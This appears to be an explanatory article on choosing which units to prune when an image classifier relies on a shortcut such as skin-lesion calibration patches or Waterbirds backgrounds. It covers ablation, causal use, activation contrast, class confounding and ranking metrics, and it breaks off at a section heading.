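# Choosing which units to prune when an image classifier relies on a shortcut

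## Shortcuts, units and pruning in an image classifier

An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples, and if an irrelevant detail accompanies a class in the training images, the network may use that detail to predict the class. One remedy is to find the parts of the trained network that handle the detail and switch them off, which is a form of pruning. This requires a criterion for choosing the parts.

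Skin cancer diagnosis is a well-studied case of shortcut learning. The public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) holds photographs of skin lesions, many with a coloured calibration patch on the skin near the lesion. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images and found patches in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. They trained a standard network, VGG16, on these data, then pasted patches into 361 malignant test images without covering the lesions. Sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the classifier labels malignant, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Filling the same regions with synthetic skin caused no comparable drop, so the fall was due to the patches themselves rather than the loss of what they covered.

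The classifier still made some use of the lesions. When the same team painted the patches out of benign test images, its prediction changed to malignant for 21.1% of them and stayed benign for the rest. The problem also occurs in newer networks. *S²COPE* (2026) reports a similar test on a classifier built on a frozen vision-language model, in which adding a patch caused errors on 74.9% of the malignant images that the model had classified correctly.

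### Artifacts, shortcuts and core features

Here, an artifact is an image feature that has no bearing on the true label, such as a patch, ruler, watermark or background. A core feature, such as a lesion, does bear on the label. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) distinguishes the two by whether a feature is always part of the object's definition or only tends to occur with the object.

A correlation between an artifact and the label is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut when the classifier relies on it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) bases its formal definition on this distinction and adds that the task determines which features are relevant. For example, ducks spend more time on water than woodpeckers do, but the water is still an artifact if the task is to recognise the bird from its own features. If the task were to classify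 habitats, the water would be the core feature and the bird the distraction.

An artifact can affect a classifier's output even if the classifier has not learned it as a shortcut. Nauta and colleagues trained a second skin-lesion classifier after painting every patch out of the training images, so it had no correlation between patches and benign lesions to learn from. Its sensitivity still fell from 0.839 to 0.512 when they pasted patches into malignant test images. The researchers suggest that the patches were unlike anything in its training data. Some of the larger drop in the original classifier may have the same cause.

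### Layers, units and the head

A network such as VGG16 is a sequence of layers, each of which computes numbers from the previous layer's output. A convolutional layer slides small learned filters across its input. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers, one for each position in the image. Here, "unit" means one of these channels; many papers use the word "neuron" instead. The grid is the unit's activation map. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, write it as $a_u(x,p)$, the output of unit $u$ at position $p$ of image $x$. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 units. Later layers may have no grid, in which case a unit is a single coordinate of the layer's output.

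At the end sits the head, a linear classifier that turns the penultimate layer into class scores. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, set out the arithmetic for networks that pool each activation map into one number before the head. If $F_k$ is the pooled activation of unit $k$ and $w_k^c$ is the head's weight from that unit to class $c$, the score of the class, leaving out a constant, is

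$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k .$$

With two classes only the gap between the scores matters. For the skin lesions it is

$$S_{\text{benign}} - S_{\text{malignant}} = \sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{benign}} - w_k^{\text{malignant}}\right) F_k ,$$

and the classifier leans towards benign when the sum is positive. ResNet-50, another common network, has 2,048 terms in this sum.

Pruning unit $k$ means deleting its term. Bau and colleagues do this by forcing the unit's output to zero, while Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) set its outgoing weights $w_k^c$ to zero in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*. In the penultimate layer, both methods give identical scores. In an earlier layer they still agree if every outgoing weight is set to zero, but the change then passes through further nonlinear layers, so no single term equals the resulting change in the score. Researchers call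 it ablation when they switch a unit off to measure what changes, and pruning when they leave it off.

Engineers have long pruned networks to make them smaller, and they usually retrain afterwards to recover the lost accuracy. Here the network is not retrained, so any change in behaviour comes from the missing units and not from new learning elsewhere. Pruning a unit removes its term from the formula on every image, including clean ones. If the unit carries evidence about both the patch and the lesion, pruning removes the lesion evidence too.

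Much of the work searches the penultimate layer, where the head's weights show directly what each unit adds to each class. *NeuronTune* (2025), for instance, treats the network as a feature extractor followed by a linear classifier and looks for affected units at the boundary between them. Other layers can be searched too. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) traced block by block how shortcuts form and found that no single layer accounts for them. Earlier blocks mostly help to encode the artifact, while later ones lose the core features.

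### Waterbirds and the ISIC patches

Waterbirds is one of two datasets that recur throughout this literature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) and land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

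The ISIC patch task comes from Rieger, Singh and colleagues' *Interpretations are Useful* (2019). They also mapped the patches' pixels by segmenting each image and keeping the segments whose colour differed sharply from skin. Class and artifact together divide each dataset into four groups. The counts below are from Le and colleagues, and other papers' counts differ slightly.

| Dataset | True class | Artifact | Training images | Test images |
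|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land background | 3,518 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird | water background | 185 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | land background | 55 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | water background | 1,037 | 642 |
| ISIC | benign | no patch | 6,314 | 3,158 |
| ISIC | benign | patch | 5,526 | 2,763 |
| ISIC | malignant | no patch | 1,571 | 821 |
| ISIC | malignant | patch | 0 | 821 |

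The last row has a zero because no malignant image in the archive carries a patch. Some work, such as *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023), therefore uses only three groups. To include the fourth, researchers have to paste patches into malignant images, so every result on that group comes from edited images.

Average accuracy hides a shortcut whenever the test images resemble the training images, because the shortcut gives the right answer on most of them. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. A ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group. They weighted the average by each group's share of the training data, in which waterbirds on land make up about 1%. Le and colleagues tested a smaller network, ResNet-18, which scored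 99% on landbirds on land, 78% on landbirds on water, 91% on waterbirds on water and 46% on waterbirds on land. They give its average as 84%, but weighting the same scores by training share gives about 96%. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) still treats worst-group accuracy as the standard measure of reliance on an artifact.

It also measures other things. Le and colleagues varied the share of mismatched backgrounds in training and tested the same birds on both backgrounds. With no mismatched birds in training, accuracy on waterbirds on land fell to 22%. With backgrounds split evenly, so the network had no correlation to exploit, it scored 98% on landbirds on either background but only 84% and 83% on waterbirds. That remaining difference between the classes is probably due to the scarcity of waterbirds in the training set, since the background cannot explain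 it.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on ISIC that recognised 64.4% of malignant lesions without a patch and 65.0% with one. Its worst-group accuracy was poor, but inserting a patch hardly changed its accuracy on malignant lesions. Their 2025 ResNet-18 scored 57% without a patch and 37% with one, which looks much more like reliance on a shortcut. If pruning the 2023 network raised its worst-group accuracy, that would not show that patches had caused the poor accuracy. Comparing accuracy on images of the same class with and without the artifact is a better test of whether a network relies on it.

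### Score, rank, cut, ablate, re-test

Methods in this field mostly follow the same routine. The researcher chooses a layer, scores each unit in it by its link to the artifact, and ranks the units. The researcher then picks a cut-off, ablates the units beyond it, and measures the group accuracies again.

The score and the cut-off are separate decisions, and a sensible ranking can still yield a bad set of units if the cut-off is in the wrong place. Le and colleagues remove units that score above a fixed threshold of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, keep the best *N* units and try many values of *N*. They also train a new linear head on the units they keep, so their experiments combine removal with relearning. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Forgery-Specific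 Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, work on detectors of faked faces, where the artifact is the trace of a particular forgery method. They select units in the top fraction for sensitivity to the method and above the median for contribution to the decision. They then multiply these units' activations by $1-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 zeroes the units, as in ordinary ablation.

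The images used to rank units should not be reused for the re-test. Bau and colleagues rank units on training images and measure the effect of removal on held-out ones, which guards against picking units that matter only by chance in the ranking sample. Tuning a cut-off for worst-group accuracy requires a third set with images from every group. For ISIC, this again means using images with pasted patches.

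### Three senses of "linked to the artifact"

The routine does not specify what the score should measure. A unit can be "linked to the artifact" in at least three senses, and in practice it can be linked in one sense but not another.

A unit *responds* to an artifact if its activation differs between images that contain the artifact and images that do not. The two sets of images may also differ in other ways. In ISIC, patches occur only beside benign lesions, and Nauta and colleagues suspect that they occur more often beside the obviously benign ones. If so, a unit that detects some ordinary sign of a benign lesion would be more active on images with patches, even if it were not sensitive to patches.

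A unit can be tied to an artifact in the sense that the artifact's *pixels drive* the unit, meaning that its activation comes from that part of the image. In the penultimate layer of their 2023 network, Le and colleagues found some units that respond to patches or other irrelevant regions and some that respond only to the lesion. They also found mixed units, which respond to the lesion when it is alone but switch to the patch when one is present, so whether the artifact drives a mixed unit depends on the image.

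It can also mean that the classifier's output *depends on* the unit because of the artifact. For a unit in the penultimate layer, this requires that the activation change when the artifact appears and that the head weight pass the change on. Suppose a patch raises one unit's activation by 4 and another's by 0.2, and their weights in the benign-minus-malignant gap are 0.01 and 2. The patch then moves the gap by 0.04 through the first unit and by 0.4 through the second, even though the second responds much less to the patch. A good lesion detector also has a large influence on the output, but not because of the artifact, so pruning it would be a mistake.

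In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) give evidence that a network can encode an artifact without using it, though their evidence is for whole layers, not single units. They trained one VGG-16 on skin lesion images with no added artifact and another on data in which 40% of melanoma images had a microscope-lens artifact inserted. Both networks encoded the artifact in their early layers when given images that contained it. The clean network filtered it out before the last few layers, while the other carried it through to the prediction. The team also scored the clean network with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the artifact from a layer's activations. When they increased the correlation between artifact and melanoma in the test images, the probe attributed up to 12% of total importance to the artifact, although the network itself had not changed.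 A score based on what can be decoded from activations therefore depends partly on the images chosen for the audit.

Each family of selection criteria measures one of these senses most directly. Differences in activation between artifact and clean images measure response. Computing them requires only access to activations and a label for each image indicating whether the artifact is present. When the shortcut is the background, no image is strictly clean, because every bird appears against some background, so the comparison is between water and land backgrounds.

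Some criteria use a mask, which marks the pixels where the artifact lies, to measure whether those pixels drive the unit's activation. Some of them compare the mask with the unit's activation map, while others trace the activation back to the input, which usually also requires gradients. Darbinyan and colleagues treat masks as richer and less common information than artifact labels. Masks can also be faulty. Nauta and colleagues found that the published ISIC masks did not always cover the whole patch and had to enlarge the masks. Other signals have no location to mark, and Singla and Feizi expect their heatmap-based method to struggle with attributes such as gender or race.

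Gradients and related attribution methods estimate how much a unit adds to the output, so they are closest to the third sense. A more direct check is to ablate the unit and measure how much of the artifact's effect disappears. Attribution methods require access to the network's weights and a choice of which class score, or difference between two class scores, to explain, but they don't require a mask. Without artifact labels, they pick out whatever matters to the chosen class, much of which will be core features in a reasonably good classifier.

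## How ablation shows whether a unit is used

To measure how much of an artifact's effect passes through a unit, a researcher needs pairs of images that are identical except for the artifact. Call the image with the artifact $x^{+}$ and the one without it $x^{-}$, and let $g$ be a class score or the gap between two class scores. For the skin lesions, $g = S_{\text{benign}} - S_{\text{malignant}}$. The artifact effect for one pair is

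$$E = g(x^{+}) - g(x^{-}).$$

If $E$ is positive, the patch moves the classifier towards benign. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of any image concept similarly, as the classifier's mean output when an intervention makes the concept present minus its mean output when an intervention makes it absent.

The researcher then ablates unit $k$, runs both images through the network again and obtains a new effect, $E_{\setminus k}$. The unit's causal use is the part of the average effect that has disappeared:

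$$U_k = \overline{E} - \overline{E_{\setminus k}} ,$$

where the bars are averages over all pairs. If patches raise the gap by 3.0 on average in the intact network and by 1.8 once a unit is off, that unit's causal use is 1.2, or 40% of the effect.

In the penultimate layer this needs no second run. The score gap there is a sum with one term per unit, so

$$U_k = \left(w_k^{\text{benign}} - w_k^{\text{malignant}}\right)\,\overline{F_k(x^{+}) - F_k(x^{-})} .$$

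The two units in the earlier example have causal uses of 0.04 and 0.4. The causal uses of all the units in the layer add up to the average artifact effect. Neither result holds in earlier layers.

### Sign and scale

Causal use can be negative. Suppose a unit becomes more active when a patch appears, but its head weights favour the malignant class. The unit then counteracts the shortcut, and pruning it might raise the average artifact effect from 3.0 to 3.5, for a causal use of −0.5. A criterion based only on how strongly units respond to patches would rank this unit high for pruning, and removing it would make the classifier rely on patches more.

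In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied a model that reconstructs radar images affected by speckle, the grainy noise of radar imaging. They replaced units' values with those from a clean version of the same scene and measured the share of lost reconstruction quality this recovered (causal use divided by the artifact effect). For 36 units that respond selectively to speckle, the share was −2.5%, meaning that removing the effect of speckle from those units made the reconstruction slightly worse.

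For skin lesions, Nauta and colleagues mainly measured the average absolute change in predicted probability. This doesn't show whether the probability rose or fell, so they also reported how often it fell and by how much. For ordinary pruning, the absolute value may be the better choice. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) wanted to make networks smaller without changing their behaviour. They kept more accuracy when they removed the units with the smallest absolute effect on the loss than when they used the signed effect. Someone pruning a shortcut needs to know the direction of the effect because they want to change one particular behaviour.

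The choice of $g$ also matters. With two classes, a score gap of 6 gives a probability of 0.9975 for benign, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. If the classifier was already confident, the effect of a patch that adds 4 to the gap therefore looks negligible when $g$ is the probability, but is clear when $g$ is the score gap.

### Why loss of accuracy is a different test

Most ablation studies measure how much worse the network performs its task without the unit. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) fixes a unit's activation at a constant and records the drop in performance. Molchanov and colleagues ablate each channel in turn and rank the channels by the change in training loss. They call this ranking the oracle.

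Measuring the change in overall accuracy after ablating a unit can't distinguish a patch detector from a lesion detector. Ablating a good lesion detector lowers accuracy even if the unit plays no part in how the classifier uses the patch. Ablating a patch detector may also lower accuracy, because a patch does indicate a benign lesion in ordinary ISIC test images. Overall accuracy also averages over classes, so it can hide opposite effects on individual classes. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network on handwritten digits and found a unit whose removal lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7%.

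Causal use doesn't measure what a unit does for clean images. Singh and Krishna found 64 units in the first block of their radar model that accounted for 44.1% of the damage from speckle. On clean images, replacing these units' activations with their averages lowered the correlation between reconstruction and true scene by 0.042, while doing the same to comparable sets of other units changed it by less than 0.002. Units that carry the artifact's effect can therefore carry core features too. A network can also reach an artifact effect of zero by giving every image the same score, which makes it useless as a classifier. For these reasons, researchers have to report clean accuracy alongside causal use.

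### What to put in the unit's place

Ablation replaces a unit's activation, usually with zero, the unit's mean over many images, or its value on the paired clean image. In the penultimate layer, all three give the same causal use if $g$ is a score gap, because any constant adds the same amount to $g(x^{+})$ and $g(x^{-})$ and cancels in the subtraction. Zero and the mean can still produce different predictions. Fixing a unit at a constant amounts to removing it and adjusting the biases of the next layer (*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, 2018), so changing the constant shifts every image's score gap equally and can move some images across the decision boundary.

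In earlier layers, the candidate replacement values can lead to different conclusions about whether a unit is causally used. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Replacing an activation deletes information about the image, and the researcher wants to measure the effect of that deletion. The replacement may also feed false or contradictory information to later layers, which they call spoofing. They searched for the constant that does the least damage and tested it on GPT-2-small, a language model, in a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, this constant caused 11.1% of the loss that zero caused and 33.0% of the loss that the mean caused. They attribute all the extra loss from zero and the mean to spoofing. They also ranked components by the effect of inserting values from a matched prompt with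 different names, the nearest equivalent of a paired clean image. This ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the zero ranking, 0.83 with the mean ranking and 0.91 with the least-damage ranking.

Zero is less clearly a bad replacement value in image classifiers than in language models. Morcos and colleagues found that zero did less damage than the mean in convolutional networks trained on small photographs. The 2018 work on cumulative ablation did not reproduce this in general, because the better choice varied with the activation function, the regularisation and the order of removal. Image classifiers may differ from language models because many of their units output exactly zero whenever their input is negative, so later layers receive many zeros during training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) argues generally for using values taken from other inputs, which at least occur naturally.

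Setting a unit's activation to zero can also change it much more than the artifact does. Suppose the activation is 5.0 on the clean image and 5.2 with the patch. Zeroing it moves the activation 26 times as far as the patch did. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe the general case, in which each replacement value is a point on a line through the unit's values on the two paired inputs. How far along the line zero falls depends on the pair, and zeroing makes the largest change, relative to the artifact's, when the two values differ little. Using the value from the clean image instead undoes exactly the change that the artifact made. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, equates the resulting change in output with what statisticians call an indirect effect, the part of a cause's influence that runs through one intermediate variable.

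The right replacement value therefore depends on the purpose. Clean-image values show whether the artifact's effect runs through the unit, but they aren't available in a deployed classifier, where images have no clean versions. Setting the unit to zero shows what pruning it will do. The gap between the methods may widen as more units are replaced. In a language model, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that zero, mean and resampled values gave results within seven points of each other when they replaced a selected group of components. When everything outside that group was replaced instead, zeros preserved 33% of predictions and resampled values preserved 3%.

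### Inserted and naturally occurring artifacts

Making paired images with and without the shortcut requires editing, and the edit itself may affect the classifier. Nauta and colleagues used software to paint patches out of benign images, so they tested it by having it fill in random ellipses in images that had no patch. If these fills barely change the classifier's output, a change after removing a real patch is probably due to the patch.

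Painting patches out measures the artifact effect on benign images, where the patch and the lesion both indicate benign, while pasting them in measures it on malignant images, where the two conflict. Malignant images with patches determine worst-group accuracy on ISIC. In a nonlinear network, a unit's causal use may differ between the two cases. Editing is less of a problem for Waterbirds because every image is already a composite, so a bird pasted onto a second background looks like any training image.

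Comparing natural images with and without patches avoids editing, but it doesn't measure $E$, because the lesions differ too. Results can also vary with the source of the images. In Singh and Krishna's synthetic scenes, 64 units accounted for 44.1% of the damage. The same 64 units accounted for 28.0% and 35.0% in manipulated images from two real satellites, though these were compared with smoothed images because no perfectly clean version existed.

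### One unit at a time, or several

Suppose two units $u$ and $v$ both equal 1 when the artifact is present and 0 when it is absent, and a later unit computes $\min(1, u+v)$. With both intact, the artifact raises the later unit from 0 to 1. Ablating $u$ alone doesn't change this, because $\min(1, 0+1) = 1$, and the same is true of $v$. Ablating both keeps the later unit at 0, so the pair has a causal use equal to the entire effect even though each unit's own causal use is zero.

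Philosophers call this overdetermination, and Mueller argues that tests which remove one component at a time systematically miss such causes. These tests can also overcount an effect. If the later unit computed $u \times v$, ablating either $u$ or $v$ would remove the whole signal, so their causal uses would add up to twice the effect of ablating both. Neither error can occur when measuring how units in the penultimate layer affect a score gap, because their contributions add. Errors can still occur with predicted labels, since a classifier may stay on the same side of the boundary after losing one unit and cross it after losing two.

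Meyes and colleagues looked for redundancy in their digit network, which had 20 units in its first hidden layer and classified 94.6% of test images correctly. They ablated these units singly and in pairs, and removing some pairs reduced accuracy by more than the two single ablations combined. The excess was largest for units 4 and 16. With units 12 and 19 both off, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes it had classified correctly when either was off alone. Gains could also exceed the sum of the single effects. Removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on fives by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points separately. Because these experiments counted correct labels, part of the excess may come from the decision boundary rather than from units that carry the same information.

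*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) avoids that difficulty by measuring a language model's loss. Oskin built a model in which many units compute an explicit "A and B" or "A and not B", and a few of these units are readable as simple categories, such as function words as opposed to content words. Ablating a single readable unit changed the loss by a negligible amount, less than 0.001 nats. Removing the whole function-word direction from the layer's output, across all the units that carry it, raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. Oskin concludes that the model uses the feature but spreads it over many units. Ablating all the logic units in every layer at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, whereas the increases from ablating each layer separately add up to about 3.5. Ablating an equal number of ordinary units raised it by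 4.63 nats, so large ablations do heavy damage even when they don't target logic units.

Removing some units can also change the sign of another unit's effect. In language models judging whether statements are true, Ahmad and colleagues found components that normally oppose the model's verdict. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal from the one or two neurons that contribute most to the verdict, these components' opposition shrank and then turned into support. If image classifiers contain such units, a measurement of causal use in the intact network may no longer be correct halfway through pruning.

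### Grading a ranking

Given a causal use for every unit, a researcher can grade any cheaper criterion by how well its ranking matches. The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between unit $i$'s position in the two rankings and there are $N$ units, then

$$S = 1 - \frac{6}{N(N^2-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2 .$$

Spearman's rank correlation runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. Molchanov and colleagues used it to compare pruning criteria with their oracle, and a random ranking scored 0.0. It is less suitable here because it counts every position equally. With five units, swapping the top two gives a correlation of 0.9, and so does swapping the bottom two, but only the first mistake matters to someone pruning one unit. In a layer where most units have a causal use close to zero, the order of those units is mostly noise, yet much of the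 correlation depends on it.

A second measure is the share of the top $k$ units that are truly used. If 20 of 512 units have a causal use above a chosen threshold, and a criterion puts 6 of them in its top 10, the share is 60%, against about 4% for a random choice. This measure evaluates the top of the ranking, which is the part that matters, but it depends on the threshold. It also has the redundancy problem, because a criterion that picked both $u$ and $v$ would get no credit for either.

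Removal curves handle redundancy better because they test sets of units. The researcher ablates units cumulatively in ranked order and plots the average artifact effect after each step. Morcos and colleagues drew such curves for accuracy, averaging over several random orders. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) zeroed units in language and translation models from the top of a ranking and then from the bottom, because if the ranking is good, removing units from the top should do far more damage. For a shortcut, removing the first few units in a good ranking brings the artifact effect close to zero while clean accuracy stays level. If the curve continues below zero, the researcher has removed too many units, since patches now push the classifier towards malignant. Every curve for the penultimate layer ends at zero, when no units are left, so the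 early part is the informative one.

### The cost

Outside the penultimate layer, measuring causal use takes one pass over the test images for each unit. VGG16 has 4,224 convolutional channels, so testing each one on the 361 malignant images from the patch experiment and their 361 patched copies takes about 3 million runs of the network. At the speed that Molchanov and colleagues measured on a 2016 graphics card, 68.3 milliseconds for 16 images, this would take under four hours. Testing every pair of channels would take about 8.9 million passes over the test images and most of a year, and testing all larger sets is impractical. Molchanov and colleagues considered even the single-unit version too computationally demanding, partly because they wanted to repeat it after each removal. Criteria that need less computation score all the units from one or a few passes, and many of them work on images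 that have no matching copy without the shortcut.

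## Scoring units by activation differences between artifact and clean images

The simplest criterion needs only a trained network and a set of images labelled for whether they contain the artifact. For each unit in a layer, the researcher pools the activation map into one number per image, averages these numbers over the artifact images and over the clean images, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is the unit's activation contrast,

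$$C_k = \overline{F_k}(\text{artifact}) - \overline{F_k}(\text{clean}) ,$$

and one pass over the images gives it for every unit in the network.

The type of pooling affects which units score highest. Suppose a patch raises 4 positions of a 14-by-14 activation map to 10 and the other 192 stay at zero. The map's maximum is 10, but its average is only 0.2. Small artifacts are therefore easier to detect with max pooling, which *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) uses. Average pooling is useful in the last layer of ResNet-50 because the network averages each map before the head, so the difference in averages measures the change that the head receives.

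A unit can support the shortcut even if its contrast is negative. Suppose a unit's activation falls by 2 when a patch appears, and its weight in the benign-minus-malignant gap is −0.5. The patch then adds 1 to the gap through this unit. Ranking by signed contrast puts the unit at the bottom, while ranking by absolute contrast puts it near the top. Neither ranking distinguishes it from a unit that counteracts the shortcut, because the contrast doesn't include the head weight.

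### Correcting for scale and outliers

Raw contrasts depend on each unit's scale, which can be arbitrary. In a network whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves all class scores the same but makes the unit's contrast ten times larger. Dividing the contrast by the standard deviation of the unit's activation, $\sigma_k$, removes this dependence. For example, a unit that rises from 20 to 26 with a standard deviation of 12 has a raw contrast of 6 and a standardised contrast of 0.5. Another unit that rises from 0.2 to 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a smaller raw contrast, 0.8, but a larger standardised contrast, 4.

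Another option is the Pearson correlation between the unit's activation and a label that equals 1 for artifact images and 0 for clean ones. If $p$ is the share of artifact images and $\sigma_k$ is taken over all the images, the correlation works out as

$$r_k = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{C_k}{\sigma_k} .$$

Since $p$ is the same for every unit, this gives the same ranking as the standardised contrast, but on a fixed scale from −1 to 1. The values still depend on $p$, so a cut-off chosen on a balanced set of images may not suit a set in which the artifact is rare.

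A few extreme images can dominate an average. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) avoids this by treating the unit as an artifact detector. It is the probability that a random artifact image activates the unit more than a random clean image does, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, a unit that outputs 0 on all clean images and on 90% of artifact images, but 50 on the remaining 10%, has a contrast of 5 but an AUROC of only 0.55. However, the AUROC ignores the size of the change. A unit that outputs 0.01 on every clean image and 0.02 on every artifact image has an AUROC of 1, even though such a small change may have no noticeable effect on the class scores.

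### Class confounding

None of these corrections helps if the artifact images and the clean images differ in class. Suppose a unit's mean activation rises by $\delta$ when a patch is present and by $\gamma$ when the lesion is benign. Its contrast is then

$$C_k = \delta + \gamma\,\big[P(\text{benign} \mid \text{patch}) - P(\text{benign} \mid \text{no patch})\big] .$$

In the ISIC training data, all patched images are benign, compared with 80% of the images without a patch. A unit that detects benign lesions perfectly and ignores patches ($\gamma = 1$, $\delta = 0$) therefore has a contrast of 0.20. The problem is worse in Waterbirds, where about 85% of the training images with a water background show waterbirds, compared with less than 2% of those with a land background. A perfect waterbird detector has a contrast of over 0.8, close to the 1.0 of a perfect water detector. Pruning by raw contrast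 could easily remove the unit that is most important for correct classification.

One remedy is to compare images within a single class, such as benign lesions with and without patches. The second term of the formula then disappears because both groups have the same class. Sampling equally from all four combinations of class and artifact has the same effect. But the images may still differ in other ways, for example if patches appear mostly beside obviously benign lesions. The groups can also be small. In Waterbirds, for example, fewer than 60 training images show a waterbird on land.

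The other remedy is to insert the artifact into clean images and average the change in activation between the original and edited versions. The two versions differ only in the artifact and any traces of the editing. The table applies both remedies to three hypothetical units, using the ISIC class proportions.

| Hypothetical unit | Mean on patched benign | Mean on clean benign | Mean on clean malignant | Raw contrast | Contrast within benign | Contrast on paired images |
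|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects benign lesions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Detects obviously benign lesions | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Detects patches | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The patch detector has the lowest raw contrast of the three units, and only the paired comparison ranks it first. In the penultimate layer, a unit's causal contribution to the score gap is its paired contrast multiplied by its weight in that gap. A researcher with paired images therefore has little reason to rank that layer's units by contrast alone.

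### Single units and learned directions as detectors

Even the best unit may detect an artifact poorly if the network spreads the information about it over many units. Pahde and colleagues tested this on skin lesion photographs, images from inside the digestive tract and chest X-rays. Three of their artifacts occurred naturally in the images: coloured band-aids (the ISIC patches), rulers and pacemakers. The team added the other three: a black microscope border, a timestamp and an increase in brightness.

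At several depths of VGG16 and ResNet50, they scored each test image first by the activation of the single unit that had best detected the artifact on validation images, and then by a weighted sum of all the layer's units. The weights, together called a direction, came from a linear classifier trained to recognise the artifact. They ranked the images by each score and measured AUROC and average precision. Average precision is the average, over all artifact images, of the share of images down to that point in the ranking that contain the artifact.

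The table gives the average precision of the best unit, followed by that of the learned direction, for an early and a late layer of each network.

| Artifact | VGG16, 4th convolutional layer | VGG16, 13th convolutional layer | ResNet50, block 1 | ResNet50, block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 0.44 / 0.99 | 0.32 / 0.98 | 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 1.00 |
| Ruler | 0.31 / 0.85 | 0.56 / 0.88 | 0.24 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.88 |
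| Microscope border | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.78 / 0.84 | 0.17 / 0.92 | 0.54 / 0.91 |
| Timestamp | 0.29 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.43 | 0.82 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.94 |
| Pacemaker | 0.08 / 0.16 | 0.41 / 0.82 | 0.13 / 0.26 | 0.95 / 0.77 |
| Brightness | 0.04 / 0.97 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 |

Across the eight layers tested in the two networks, the direction had the higher average precision in 44 of 48 comparisons and the single unit in three, with one tie. The single unit's advantage was large in two cases, pacemakers in the last block of ResNet50 and timestamps in the last convolutional layer of VGG16. Pacemakers are hard to detect in early layers with either method, so the choice of layer matters for directions too. The best layer for detecting an artifact may also differ from the best layer for locating it within the image.

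AUROC can hide much of the gap between units and directions. In the 13th layer of VGG16, the best band-aid unit had an AUROC of 0.97 but an average precision of only 0.32. This happens when artifact images are rare, because even a small share of wrongly ranked clean images can then outnumber the artifact images near the top of the list. Class confounding may also have inflated the band-aid scores. Band-aids occur in only one of the dataset's eight lesion classes, common moles, so a unit that responds to common moles would also score above chance on band-aids.

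The team selected units by how well they separated artifact images from clean ones. They did not ablate the units in this test, so a unit with a perfect score might have no effect on the diagnosis. The results do suggest that pruning a single unit would often leave much of the information about the artifact in the layer.

A unit's weight in a learned direction can also be a misleading pruning score. Suppose one unit responds to both patches and bright lighting, and another responds only to lighting. Subtracting the second from the first gives a better patch detector, so the linear classifier puts a large negative weight on a unit that does not respond to patches. For this reason, Pahde and colleagues recommend a different direction when the aim is to model the artifact rather than just detect it. Each entry is the covariance between a unit's activation and the artifact label, divided by the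 variance of the label. For a label of 0 or 1, this equals the unit's activation contrast.

### Muting units of a sparse autoencoder

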